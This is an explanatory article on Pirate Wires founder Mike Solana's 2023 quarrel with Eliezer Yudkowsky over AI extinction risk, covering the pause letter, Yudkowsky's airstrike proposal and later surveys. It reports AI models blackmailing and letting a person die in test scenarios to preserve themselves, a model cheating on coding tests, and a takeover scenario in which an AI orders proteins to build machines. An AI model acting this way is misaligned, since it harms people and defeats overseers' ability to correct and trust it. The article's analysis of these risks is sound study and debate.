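# Pirate Wires on Eliezer Yudkowsky and AI "doomers" after ChatGPT

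## Pirate Wires, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Pirate Wires is an American media company that covers technology, politics and culture. In 2023 its founder and editor-in-chief, Mike Solana, attacked the argument that advanced AI will kill everyone and ridiculed its proponents, whom opponents call "doomers". His main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who has warned of that outcome for more than twenty years. At the end of March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, and Solana responded in April.

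The timing owed a good deal to OpenAI, which had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. Until then, the debate about existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future) had mostly been confined to a small circle of researchers and two overlapping movements. The rationalists are a community, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and they fund much of the work on AI risk. In the spring of 2023, newspapers and politicians took up the subject too.

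### Who pays for Pirate Wires

Solana started Pirate Wires as a newsletter in the summer of 2020. Its early money came from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, and from Thiel himself. Solana also worked at the firm. Reason's *Mike Solana* (2022) introduced him as a vice president, and Founders Fund lists him as its chief marketing officer. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana (2024) mentioned a later financing round eighteen months earlier, around January 2023, but didn't name the investors. The company also relies on subscriptions. In *About Us*, Solana defends the paywall by arguing that writing done for advertising revenue on social media all ends up sounding the same.

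In "The Most Opinionated Man in America", an October 2024 profile in The Atlantic, Christopher Beam raised the fair question of whether the investors' money influences the coverage. Solana maintained that Pirate Wires is fully independent. On *The TRUTH about VC Media*, a Newcomer podcast episode, one tech journalist said that Pirate Wires is not really a Founders Fund product, but that the firm has understood that it is cooler to have its people visible in public than to look corporate.

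Solana's employer, Founders Fund, had money in OpenAI and stood to gain if the company prospered, which readers of his attacks on its critics ought to know. In January 2023 the fund agreed to buy shares from existing holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $29 billion, as Mascarenhas and Clark reported in The Information's *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale* (2024). Several venture firms took part in the sale, which came to just over $300 million according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation*, so Founders Fund's stake was at most a fraction of that. It did not buy when OpenAI's staff and investors sold more shares late in 2023, at a valuation of $86 billion, and it largely stayed out of generative AI, which produces text and images. Thiel had also been an early donor to Yudkowsky's own institute in the 2000s. The stake in OpenAI is a poor guide to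 what Solana wrote, since his essays on AI before April 2023 are much less friendly to the industry than a shareholder would want.

### Solana on AI before the quarrel

Solana's essay *Rorschach* (2018), which predates Pirate Wires, opens with his position: "I don't fear artificial intelligence, I fear people who fear artificial intelligence." The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Solana meant something stronger, a conscious machine that wants things, chiefly to live, and is just clever enough to make itself cleverer. In his account, each improvement speeds up the next, so a machine created on a Tuesday morning might be omnipotent by Friday.

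Solana argues that people have almost no basis for guessing what a superintelligent machine would want. A labradoodle cannot fathom why its owner does anything, and he puts the distance between the cleverest human and this machine at a thousand times the distance between dog and human. People therefore fall back on what they know of their own minds, and their predictions reveal something about them, as a patient's description of an inkblot does. Solana concludes that anyone who imagines a monster is probably afraid of something exactly like himself. He exempts people who picked up the fear from their neighbours or from films, and directs the charge at those who have thought hard enough about the matter to write a book or start a company.

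The argument is clever, but it proves less than Solana wants. If nobody can know what a superhuman mind would want, then nobody can know that it would leave people alone, and the optimist is projecting too. Projection also explains Hollywood's vengeful machines much better than it explains the one Yudkowsky describes, which has no feelings about people either way. Solana mentions the possibility that a superintelligence might hardly notice humanity, but then moves on to the monstrous kind.

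Four years later, Solana had real products to write about. *Demonic*, which Pirate Wires (2022) published that September, takes its title from a viral thread in which an artist using an image generator kept getting the same haunted-looking woman. Solana plays with the idea that someone had opened a gateway to Hell, but the piece is a serious one about what such tools would do to creative work. He admired the tools. When he asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for a cat riding a rocket in the style of Monet, he called the silly result a historic breakthrough. He imagined training a language model on everything he had written, so that he could finish in an hour what took him ten or twelve.

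His doubts in *Demonic* concern money and culture. Artists whose pictures were in the training data were asking why nobody paid them. Solana thought they had a point, or at least that the usual defence, that all artists copy one another, could not explain where original work comes from. He also feared that culture might stagnate. If a machine could make adequate pictures at a thousandth of the price, talented people would not become artists, and later machines would keep recombining work from when people were still paid to invent. He ended by saying that the engineers deserved parades and that everyone should proceed "with some caution".

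In *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, Solana widened the question from art to everything else. He wrote it in January 2023, the week the entrepreneur Josh Browder announced a plan to put robot lawyers into court. Solana now expected AI to bring neither the heaven nor the hell that people had argued about for half a century. He thought existing systems were nowhere near powerful enough to end the world by accident. Instead, they would take over many jobs, piecemeal and without much notice, from call centres to accounting to nearly all legal work, and nobody could predict the effects on politics and religion.

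Solana accused the "techno optimists" building advanced AI of an "abject failure" to describe a future with it that anyone might want, and he observed that most companies in the field had barely stated a business goal. He worried most about who controlled the models, which were very expensive and belonged to a handful of people. Those people, he argued, would decide what an AI teacher taught and what an AI moderator counted as hate speech, while appearing impartial. "Alignment" normally means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, but Solana wrote that the alignment that mattered was between the men who control the robots and everyone else. He closed by asking who watches the watchmen.

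In *Chaos*, Solana mocks Yudkowsky as the man who thinks humanity should at least die with dignity. He reports with mock relief that even Yudkowsky did not consider ChatGPT an AGI, which left "at least five years or so" before the slaughter of the children. The joke is also part of his argument, because he set extinction aside on the grounds that even the most ardent doomsayers, as he put it, admitted it was some way off. He hedged by writing that robots were not killing humans "(yet)". This claim about timing could be right for 2023 without answering someone who asks what happens when the machines improve.

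Solana has continued to reject the label of techno-optimist. In his 2024 account of the company, he says he values technology and business in themselves but criticises particular firms all the time, and that this may best define his work. The record up to early 2023 supports that description.

### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training, the computation that produces a model, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations can afford this, so a halt is at least conceivable. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted the labs to use it to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. If the labs would not stop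 voluntarily, the signers wanted governments to step in. They worried about risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation.

When Business Insider reported on the letter, it had 1,125 signers, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The total later passed 30,000. Some of the early names were false, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute stopped displaying new signatures for a while so that it could catch up on checking them. The false names were embarrassing and made the letter easy to mock, but they have no bearing on whether Bengio and Russell were right.

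No leading lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Musk founded an AI company that year, and all the leading labs have since trained models well beyond GPT-4. The letter did bring the idea of stopping to a wide audience, and it gave Yudkowsky an occasion for his essay.

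### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter. He thought a six-month pause was better than none and said he respected those who had signed, but he believed they understated the danger and asked for too little.

According to a later profile in TIME (2023), Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and in 2009 started LessWrong, the website around which the rationalists gathered. He is one of the founders of the field of alignment. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. He was serious, although it was April Fools' Day. A MIRI spokesperson explained that the institute does not match its employees' retirement savings because it expects AI to disrupt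 the future too much, for better or worse, for such planning to make sense. Yudkowsky had given up on anyone building AI safely, so he turned to persuading people not to build it, starting with an appearance on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023.

The pause letter referred to AI with "human-competitive" intelligence. In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky argues that the danger begins later, once AI is smarter than people. He says nobody can calculate the critical thresholds in advance, so a lab might cross one without noticing. If somebody builds a smarter-than-human AI under present conditions, he expects every human and all other biological life on Earth to die shortly afterwards. He presents this as the obvious result, not a remote possibility.

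His argument has two parts, one about an AI's goals and one about its abilities. He first argues that an AI will not care about people, or any sentient life, unless somebody builds that care into it. He thinks this is possible in principle, but nobody knows how to do it, and current systems make it harder because they consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" that their own makers cannot read. An AI without that care would not need to hate people to harm them, since they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

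On the second, Yudkowsky compares a fight between humanity and a hostile superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, or to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He asks the reader to picture an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people do and starts out inside computers but need not stay there. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, and he suggests that an AI with only an internet connection could use these laboratories to build artificial life or machines that manufacture at the molecular scale. The AI would not need to be conscious to do any of this. He treats consciousness as a separate moral problem, arguing that since nobody can tell whether these systems are aware, people may one day create minds that have rights and continue to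 own them.

Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was too short because work on AI safety had hardly begun. More than sixty years passed between the first research on AI and GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing literally everyone, could easily take half as long. He saw no plan for doing it faster. OpenAI said it intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, which he thought should make any sensible person panic. He believed DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all.

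More time would help less if people could learn from AI accidents, as they did with aeroplanes and bridges. Yudkowsky replies that a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it, so engineers would have to get the first critical attempt right. He says the field does not meet even the standards for a bridge carrying a couple of thousand cars. This argument depends less on his extreme confidence than his others do. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten, and agrees that the error would be final, already has a reason to reject trial and error.

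The essay's argument is weakest in the step from an indifferent AI to human extinction. Yudkowsky says what an uncaring AI could do with human atoms, but he barely argues that it would, or that the systems then being built would become the single-minded planner he has in mind. He has written hundreds of articles on the dangers of AI, more than a magazine piece can cover, but ordinary readers still noticed the gap. When effective altruists discussed the essay on their forum, under its title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one described showing it to four friends outside the movement. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured slowing down. The second also wanted safeguards, but thought the piece was overwrought and its argument was missing steps.

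Some of what readers found overwrought was deliberate. Yudkowsky quotes an email from his partner about her daughter Nina, who had lost a tooth on the day they saw GPT-4's results on standardised tests, and writes about the fear that the girl will not live to grow up. He says people who feel that grief are past the point of "playing political chess" over a six-month pause. He also says that many researchers privately expect a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue without them. He sees this as a collective action problem that the industry cannot solve alone, so the rest of humanity has to solve it.

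### What he proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to all new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If the United States went first, he wrote, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He might exempt AI trained only for problems in biology, provided it was not trained on text from the internet or to the point where it talks or plans, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

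The rest of the programme targets hardware, which is easier to track than ideas. Governments would shut down all the large clusters of specialised processors (GPUs) on which labs train their biggest models, and would track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training. The cap would have to fall year by year, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad.

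To enforce the moratorium, Yudkowsky wanted governments to act even against countries outside the agreement. If intelligence showed that such a country was building a GPU cluster, they should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. People went on to argue about exactly what these sentences commit him to.

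Two days later, in a note on the essay, he granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that threatening a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. He offered one precedent, Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. He still preferred his plan to one that needed every country's signature, which he thought would be impossible. A coalition of nuclear powers could act even if a country such as Russia refused to join. He did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal, and he expected everyone to die.

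Whether Yudkowsky's plan seems reasonable depends largely on how likely one thinks AI doom is. A commenter on the effective altruists' forum praised his consistency, reasoning that a much greater risk of nuclear war is worth running for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%. The commenter, who put the chance below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" at that figure. Ranking the AI catastrophe as worse than nuclear war also assumes that a nuclear war would leave survivors and that a superhuman AI would not. A reader can accept that assumption and still reject the airstrikes if the AI catastrophe seems unlikely enough or the strikes seem unlikely to prevent it.

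The essay reached many people who had not heard of Yudkowsky. A reporter raised it at a White House press briefing, and within weeks Solana wrote a reply, treating fear of AI as a bid for status and asking where the evidence was.

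## Solana's case that fear of AI is a status signal without evidence

Solana answered the TIME essay in the lead piece of his weekly digest, probably published on Tuesday 4 April 2023, judging by the news in it. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* he argues that clever people profess to fear AI because it makes them look clever, and that they have no evidence of a coming apocalypse. He also tells a cautionary tale from the making of the atomic bomb, and concedes more to the people he mocks than the title suggests.

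### Fear as a mark of intelligence

Solana expected journalists to dislike AI, but he was puzzled by critics who liked business and technology, knew the subject and still thought AI would kill them. He attributes their fear to status-seeking. AI stands for intelligence itself, he argues, so anyone who fears it in public gets to "peacock some unique insight into intelligence". When most of Yudkowsky's fans announce that everyone is going to die, Solana takes them to mean "I'm one of the smart ones who gets it." He says others in the industry hesitate to call the idea silly because they have reputations for thoughtfulness to protect, and jokes that he never had one.

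This is probably partly right, since people do pick up opinions from those they admire. But a person's motive for holding a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A medical student may learn the signs of a rare cancer only to impress a consultant, but that motive has no bearing on whether a patient has the cancer.

The argument gives a reason to discount testimony. If a hundred engineers each concluded independently that AI was dangerous, their agreement would count for a lot, but if ninety of them took the view from the other ten, it would count for little more than ten opinions. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI must be dangerous because so many clever people in San Francisco say so. But it doesn't address those people's reasons, and it applies equally to optimists, who also have friends and reputations. It also doesn't explain Yudkowsky, who held his view for two decades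 while it won him little standing outside a small circle, though Solana aims the charge mainly at Yudkowsky's fans.

The effective altruists' forum later had a similar quarrel about money. It began with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, which attacked Yudkowsky. The three founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, and one commenter found the paper hard to read in good faith given what they stood to gain. Another replied that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, paid him $600,000 a year and that he would probably lose that income if he declared the risk low. Yudkowsky answered that he had once accepted a gift of cryptocurrency partly so he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. Barnett thought the opinions of one's social circle mattered much more than money, which is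 close to Solana's theory but applies to everyone. The quarrel was about motives and produced no evidence about the risk from AI.

### How niche the fear is

Solana calls the believers "a very niche subculture of Bay Area zealots". By contrast, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, two writers he published later that month, complain in their 2024 book that "AI safetyism" has become dominant in Silicon Valley (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). Surveys of researchers give a better idea of how common the belief is, though the results depend heavily on the question asked.

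*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, every respondent was asked two questions about such outcomes. The median was 5% for three of the four wordings used and 10% for the other.

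O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such surveys treat researchers as forecasters. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked more than 4,000 researchers who had published papers on AI to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. About a tenth each named malicious use, misuse and misinformation, and 5.1% named hype. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 7.6% of the people invited responded, and more than three-quarters of the sample worked in universities or research organisations.

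The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Solana can fairly say that few researchers shared Yudkowsky's preoccupation, but not that they thought it absurd, since a 5% chance of extinction is very high by the standards of any other industry.

Some of the alarm does come from the sort of self-selected crowd Solana had in mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. But in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental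 convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because only people who are already worried study them.

Opinion has shifted since Solana wrote. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that worry about AI is confined to a niche subculture.

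Prominent people have also signed public warnings about AI. Eight weeks after Solana's piece, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed both statements. Signatures are the evidence most vulnerable to Solana's argument, since people sign public statements partly to be seen signing them.

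The labs' own staff are harder for Solana to dismiss, because they had seen the unreleased systems and he had made that a test of credibility. He had pointed out that Yudkowsky, by his own admission, had no special knowledge of what OpenAI was building and was "playing with the same chatbot" as everyone else. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because those models had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish what thousands of employees think, and a model may be unsafe to release without threatening humanity's survival. Anthropic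 has also long recruited from the circles Solana was describing.

At least one of them, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, spoke under his own name. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). By then the fear had spread so far beyond the industry that expressing it no longer did much to make someone seem exceptionally intelligent. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

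### "Magic" and the missing anecdote

Solana's second argument is about AI itself. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which an AI orders proteins by email and works up to artificial life, and Solana replies, "So, magic, basically." He then complains that people who expect an imminent AI apocalypse have "no anecdote in their favor at all".

The first step of that route is ordinary commerce, but the later steps are speculation, and Solana is right to point out the jump. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the route is only an illustration, and that someone playing a far stronger chess player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Solana weakens his own objection a paragraph later when he agrees that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent to predict, because then nobody could be expected to describe its plan. But the chess comparison assumes that intelligence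 alone can win control of the physical world, where experiments take time and factories need building. Nobody has shown that it can, whereas thousands of games show that skill wins at chess.

The missing anecdote is weaker evidence than it seems. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone and someone who thinks it would be harmless would both have been almost certain that humanity would survive the chatbots of 2023, so its survival barely changes the odds between their views.

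A prediction about something new can still be sound if it rests on sound premises. Engineers can work out that a bridge will fall under a load it has never carried, because they have tested the steel. The argument for fearing AI rests on the premises that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want, and that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could overpower people. Researchers can look for signs of the first in today's systems, so Solana could more fairly ask what they have found.

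Solana attributes only one testable forecast to Yudkowsky, and he does so from memory. He recalls hearing Yudkowsky say in person that everyone would be dying "by 2027 or so", but doesn't say when or where he heard it. That makes it weak evidence of what Yudkowsky predicted. Still, the underlying complaint is fair, because a forecaster who avoids dates is hard to prove wrong.

### The objection restated in 2025

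Barnett and colleagues made Solana's case again with much more care. They were answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, which they found full of parables with almost no data. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, since they say it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. They argue that a theory can't be falsified in practice if it only makes predictions about future superintelligences. They think this resembles theology, with its long chains of reasoning about ultrapowerful beings and the coming end of the world.

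Barnett and colleagues' best argument is about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains very little of what ends up in a brain, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like an upbringing, and that "You do get what you train for." A child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

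This seriously weakens the evolutionary analogy but doesn't remove the worry. Training shapes how a model behaves on its training examples, and Yudkowsky worries about what a more powerful model would do in situations nobody could try out in advance.

The book's online appendix lists some observed misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario to save themselves. Another model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is rare and distinctly human, so it counts against the prediction of alien motives. One commenter on the forum doubted that killing for self-preservation was so distinctly human. Another thought human-like malice in a powerful AI might well deserve attention, but as a separate argument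 from the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. That seems right, though the distinction would matter little to people harmed by such a system.

The cheating also complicates the claim that you get what you train for. A developer who rewards a model for writing code that passes tests may get a model that cheats on the tests. The training then produces what it rewarded but not what the developer wanted, and Yudkowsky worries about that gap.

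Barnett and colleagues themselves count this kind of behaviour among the most plausible future risks. They expect developers to deal with it the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong. As evidence they cite OpenAI's models, which they say became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone at the company finding a general solution to alignment.

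None of the misbehaviour in the appendix, such as a model cheating at coding, meets Solana's demand for "real evidence of actual, impending, literal apocalypse". But it may be impossible to meet his standard in time, since proof might arrive only when the system was already too strong to stop. Barnett and colleagues doubt that AI will reach that point suddenly. They expect a long middle stage in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft can, and people can still correct mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks that lessons learned while an AI is weak may fail once it is strong. Neither side can test its view of that transition beforehand, so the charge of unfalsifiability applies in part to both. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, predicts that developers will solve alignment step by step, but grants that the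 thin evidence for the arguments for doom "does not mean they're wrong".

### Teller and the burning atmosphere

Solana supports his case with an anecdote. By his account, the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that one atomic blast might ignite the atmosphere and turn the Earth into a small sun. Another physicist, Arthur Compton, argued that work in nuclear science should stop even if the risk was minuscule. The work continued, Solana writes, and "now we have nuclear power."

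The first half is accurate. Teller raised the possibility that summer at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer. He feared that a bomb might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the energy released would spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who was also there, soon found mistakes in the reasoning. Oppenheimer still took the question to Compton, who was overseeing the research.

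Solana is wrong about what Compton wanted. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalls agreeing with Oppenheimer that the calculations had to continue, and that the bombs must not be built unless the results showed firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea. The physicists produced an answer before the first test in July 1945. For the fire to spread, fusion had to release energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, and in their calculations the losses were always larger. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They thought a runaway reaction unlikely at any temperature, but still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and the experimental basis thin.

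Teller's case partly supports Solana, because a brilliant man imagined the end of the world and his colleagues' calculations dispelled the fear. But they could do those calculations because they had a theory of nuclear reactions, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superhuman mind would do. Under Compton's rule, the labs would have to stop until they had one, which is more or less Yudkowsky's position. The case is also irrelevant to nuclear power, because Teller's worry was about bombs, and a reactor was running in Chicago by December 1942.

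Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test yielded about 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. As a result, fallout poisoned islanders and Japanese fishermen. If the physicists had made a similar error about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, everyone would have died.

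### What Solana grants

Solana accepts a good part of the case he is attacking. He agrees that nobody can conceive of what a vastly superior mind would want or do. The broad criticism that producing something fundamentally incomprehensible is dangerous and stupid "resonates" with him. He wants the labs to be much more open about their goals and long-term strategy, and suspects they have little of either.

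Two weeks later he introduced *Against Safetyism* (2023), by Hobart and Huber, with a note saying he was not "a blind accelerationist" and that concern was generally justified. He also wrote that safetyism was "perhaps, more dangerous than any of the field's most existential concerns". Since nothing is worse than extinction, this makes sense only if he thought extinction was very unlikely or that halting progress could itself be fatal. Hobart and Huber suggest the latter in their book, citing opposition to nuclear energy as an example of the effects of excessive caution.

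Hobart and Huber object in the opening of the essay, which RealClearBooks also carried, that doom scenarios assume nobody can contain AI or build safety into it, or that a superintelligence will "invariably turn evil". The objection about evil applies to popular versions of the fear but not to Yudkowsky's, which requires only that the AI be indifferent to humans.

Pirate Wires also ran a piece by Jon Stokes, which Solana linked in the same digest as his attack on Yudkowsky. Stokes argued that OpenAI had deliberately held back GPT-4 so that society could adjust in stages. His main evidence was that the company could predict a large model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. He took this to mean that OpenAI had chosen GPT-4's scores in advance. But OpenAI said it wanted such predictions because it is impractical to tune very large training runs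 one by one. Stokes counted himself among the accelerationists, yet he thought accidentally training an AGI "would be very bad" and that people should feel fortunate if OpenAI really was holding back.

Solana and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about the nature of a superhuman AI than about who bears the burden of proof. Solana would let the work continue until someone showed him that it was about to end in disaster, while Yudkowsky would stop it until someone showed that it wouldn't. Solana's concessions make his position harder to defend, because a mind that nobody can predict may give no warning that would satisfy him. But they don't commit him to Yudkowsky's remedy, since a person can think it reckless to build such a machine and still consider a worldwide halt, backed by the threat of airstrikes, more dangerous.

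## The dispute over airstrikes and violence

Solana objected most to the TIME essay's proposed remedy, which he thought was violent. He quoted the most disputed sentences word for word, but his summaries of them are less reliable.

### What Yudkowsky wrote and how Solana retold it

According to Solana, the essay argues that the world should accept a greater risk of nuclear war rather than let OpenAI release its newest chatbot. Yudkowsky did want nuclear powers to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that helped prevent large training runs. But Solana added the part about the chatbot. GPT-4 had already been out for two weeks. Yudkowsky wanted to halt the training of its successors, and he was weighing the risk of nuclear war against the death of everyone.

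The exaggeration still contains a fair point. If nobody can tell in advance which training run is dangerous, Yudkowsky's coalition would have to treat all large runs alike, and it might risk a nuclear war to stop one that would only have produced a better chatbot.

Solana's list of the proposals is more accurate. He describes the moratorium correctly, including the lack of exemptions for governments and armies. He then says Yudkowsky wants to "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters, including any nuclear power". Yudkowsky had written about being willing to destroy a data centre in a country outside the agreement, and Solana makes this sound like a policy of attacking the country. But Solana is right to include nuclear powers. Yudkowsky's sentence about a nuclear exchange implies that they could be targets too, and Yudkowsky soon confirmed this.

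Solana also claims that the only non-speculative violence in the scenario is what Yudkowsky had just proposed. But the airstrikes were hypothetical too, since they depended on a country defying a treaty that didn't exist. Solana makes a stronger point when he asks whether anyone should be willing to bomb a nuclear superpower to avert a speculative apocalypse. Yudkowsky's answer is yes, though he would dispute the word "speculative".

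### The clarification

Yudkowsky responded to his critics on Twitter within days, denying that he had suggested nuclear strikes. The coalition he had in mind would use conventional weapons against a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, even if the country building it had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and saw no need to break it. He wanted governments to announce this policy in advance because wars have started when one country misjudged what would make another fight.

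Solana accused Yudkowsky of trying to "obfuscate" his statements, both on Twitter and on Lex Fridman's podcast. He reprinted the sentences, which he refused to "politely pretend not spoken", and repeated "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals. But Yudkowsky's clarification did not retract what he had said about an airstrike or the risk of nuclear retaliation. He denied only proposing a nuclear first strike, which Solana had not accused him of, and the sentences Solana reprinted are consistent with that denial.

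Yudkowsky overstates his case when he says the meaning is plain to anyone who hasn't already heard a false account of it. A fellow rationalist who reposted his explanation thought that some members of the community had probably misread the essay on their own. Yudkowsky had also said something much closer to what he was denying. In an interview before the TIME essay, he imagined a world that had survived because the United States and China had signed a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons. When a reader brought this up in 2026, he said he had been improvising and had forgotten the remark, which he withdrew and apologised for.

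Yudkowsky has also complained that opponents invented a quotation in which he calls for "bombing datacenters". Solana's headline, *Bomb the Data Centers*, is a paraphrase, and destroying a building from the air is bombing it. But the phrase omits who would do the bombing and under what conditions, and Yudkowsky's defence depends on both.

### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky distinguishes force that states use to uphold laws from violence that private people decide on themselves. He wrote in 2023 that people who defy a law go to prison, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. Enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought anyone proposing a law should admit that enforcing it can do such harm, and that his critics were punishing him for being frank. He also thinks some lawful force is wrong, such as the enforcement of many local restrictions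 on building, but he would not shoot a city councillor for it.

In April 2026, shortly after a man attacked the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, Yudkowsky published a long essay arguing that only law could prevent extinction. He distinguishes state force from violence by individuals because, in a country that works reasonably well, state force comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. They know, for example, that nobody will shoot them over taxes if they pay them. The rules may be unjust, but people can at least predict the violence and avoid it, which they can't do if any stranger with a grievance might attack them.

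He wants the ban on superhuman AI to work the same way. A treaty would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and every government would know what would happen if it built one elsewhere. His example is North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a secret data centre, the United States and China would first tell it to shut the site down, and would destroy the site with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He doubts North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for its rulers.

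This is a good answer to anyone who takes "airstrike" to mean terrorism by individuals, but it is less convincing when applied to relations between states. Unlike a national law, which binds everyone in the country, a treaty normally binds only the governments that sign it. Yudkowsky concedes this, yet the airstrikes he proposes could hit a country that hadn't signed. His precedent, Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, is a poor example of lawful force, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. A government that had received a clear warning could avoid the strike by obeying, but the people in its cities and the coalition's cities would have no such choice about a nuclear exchange.

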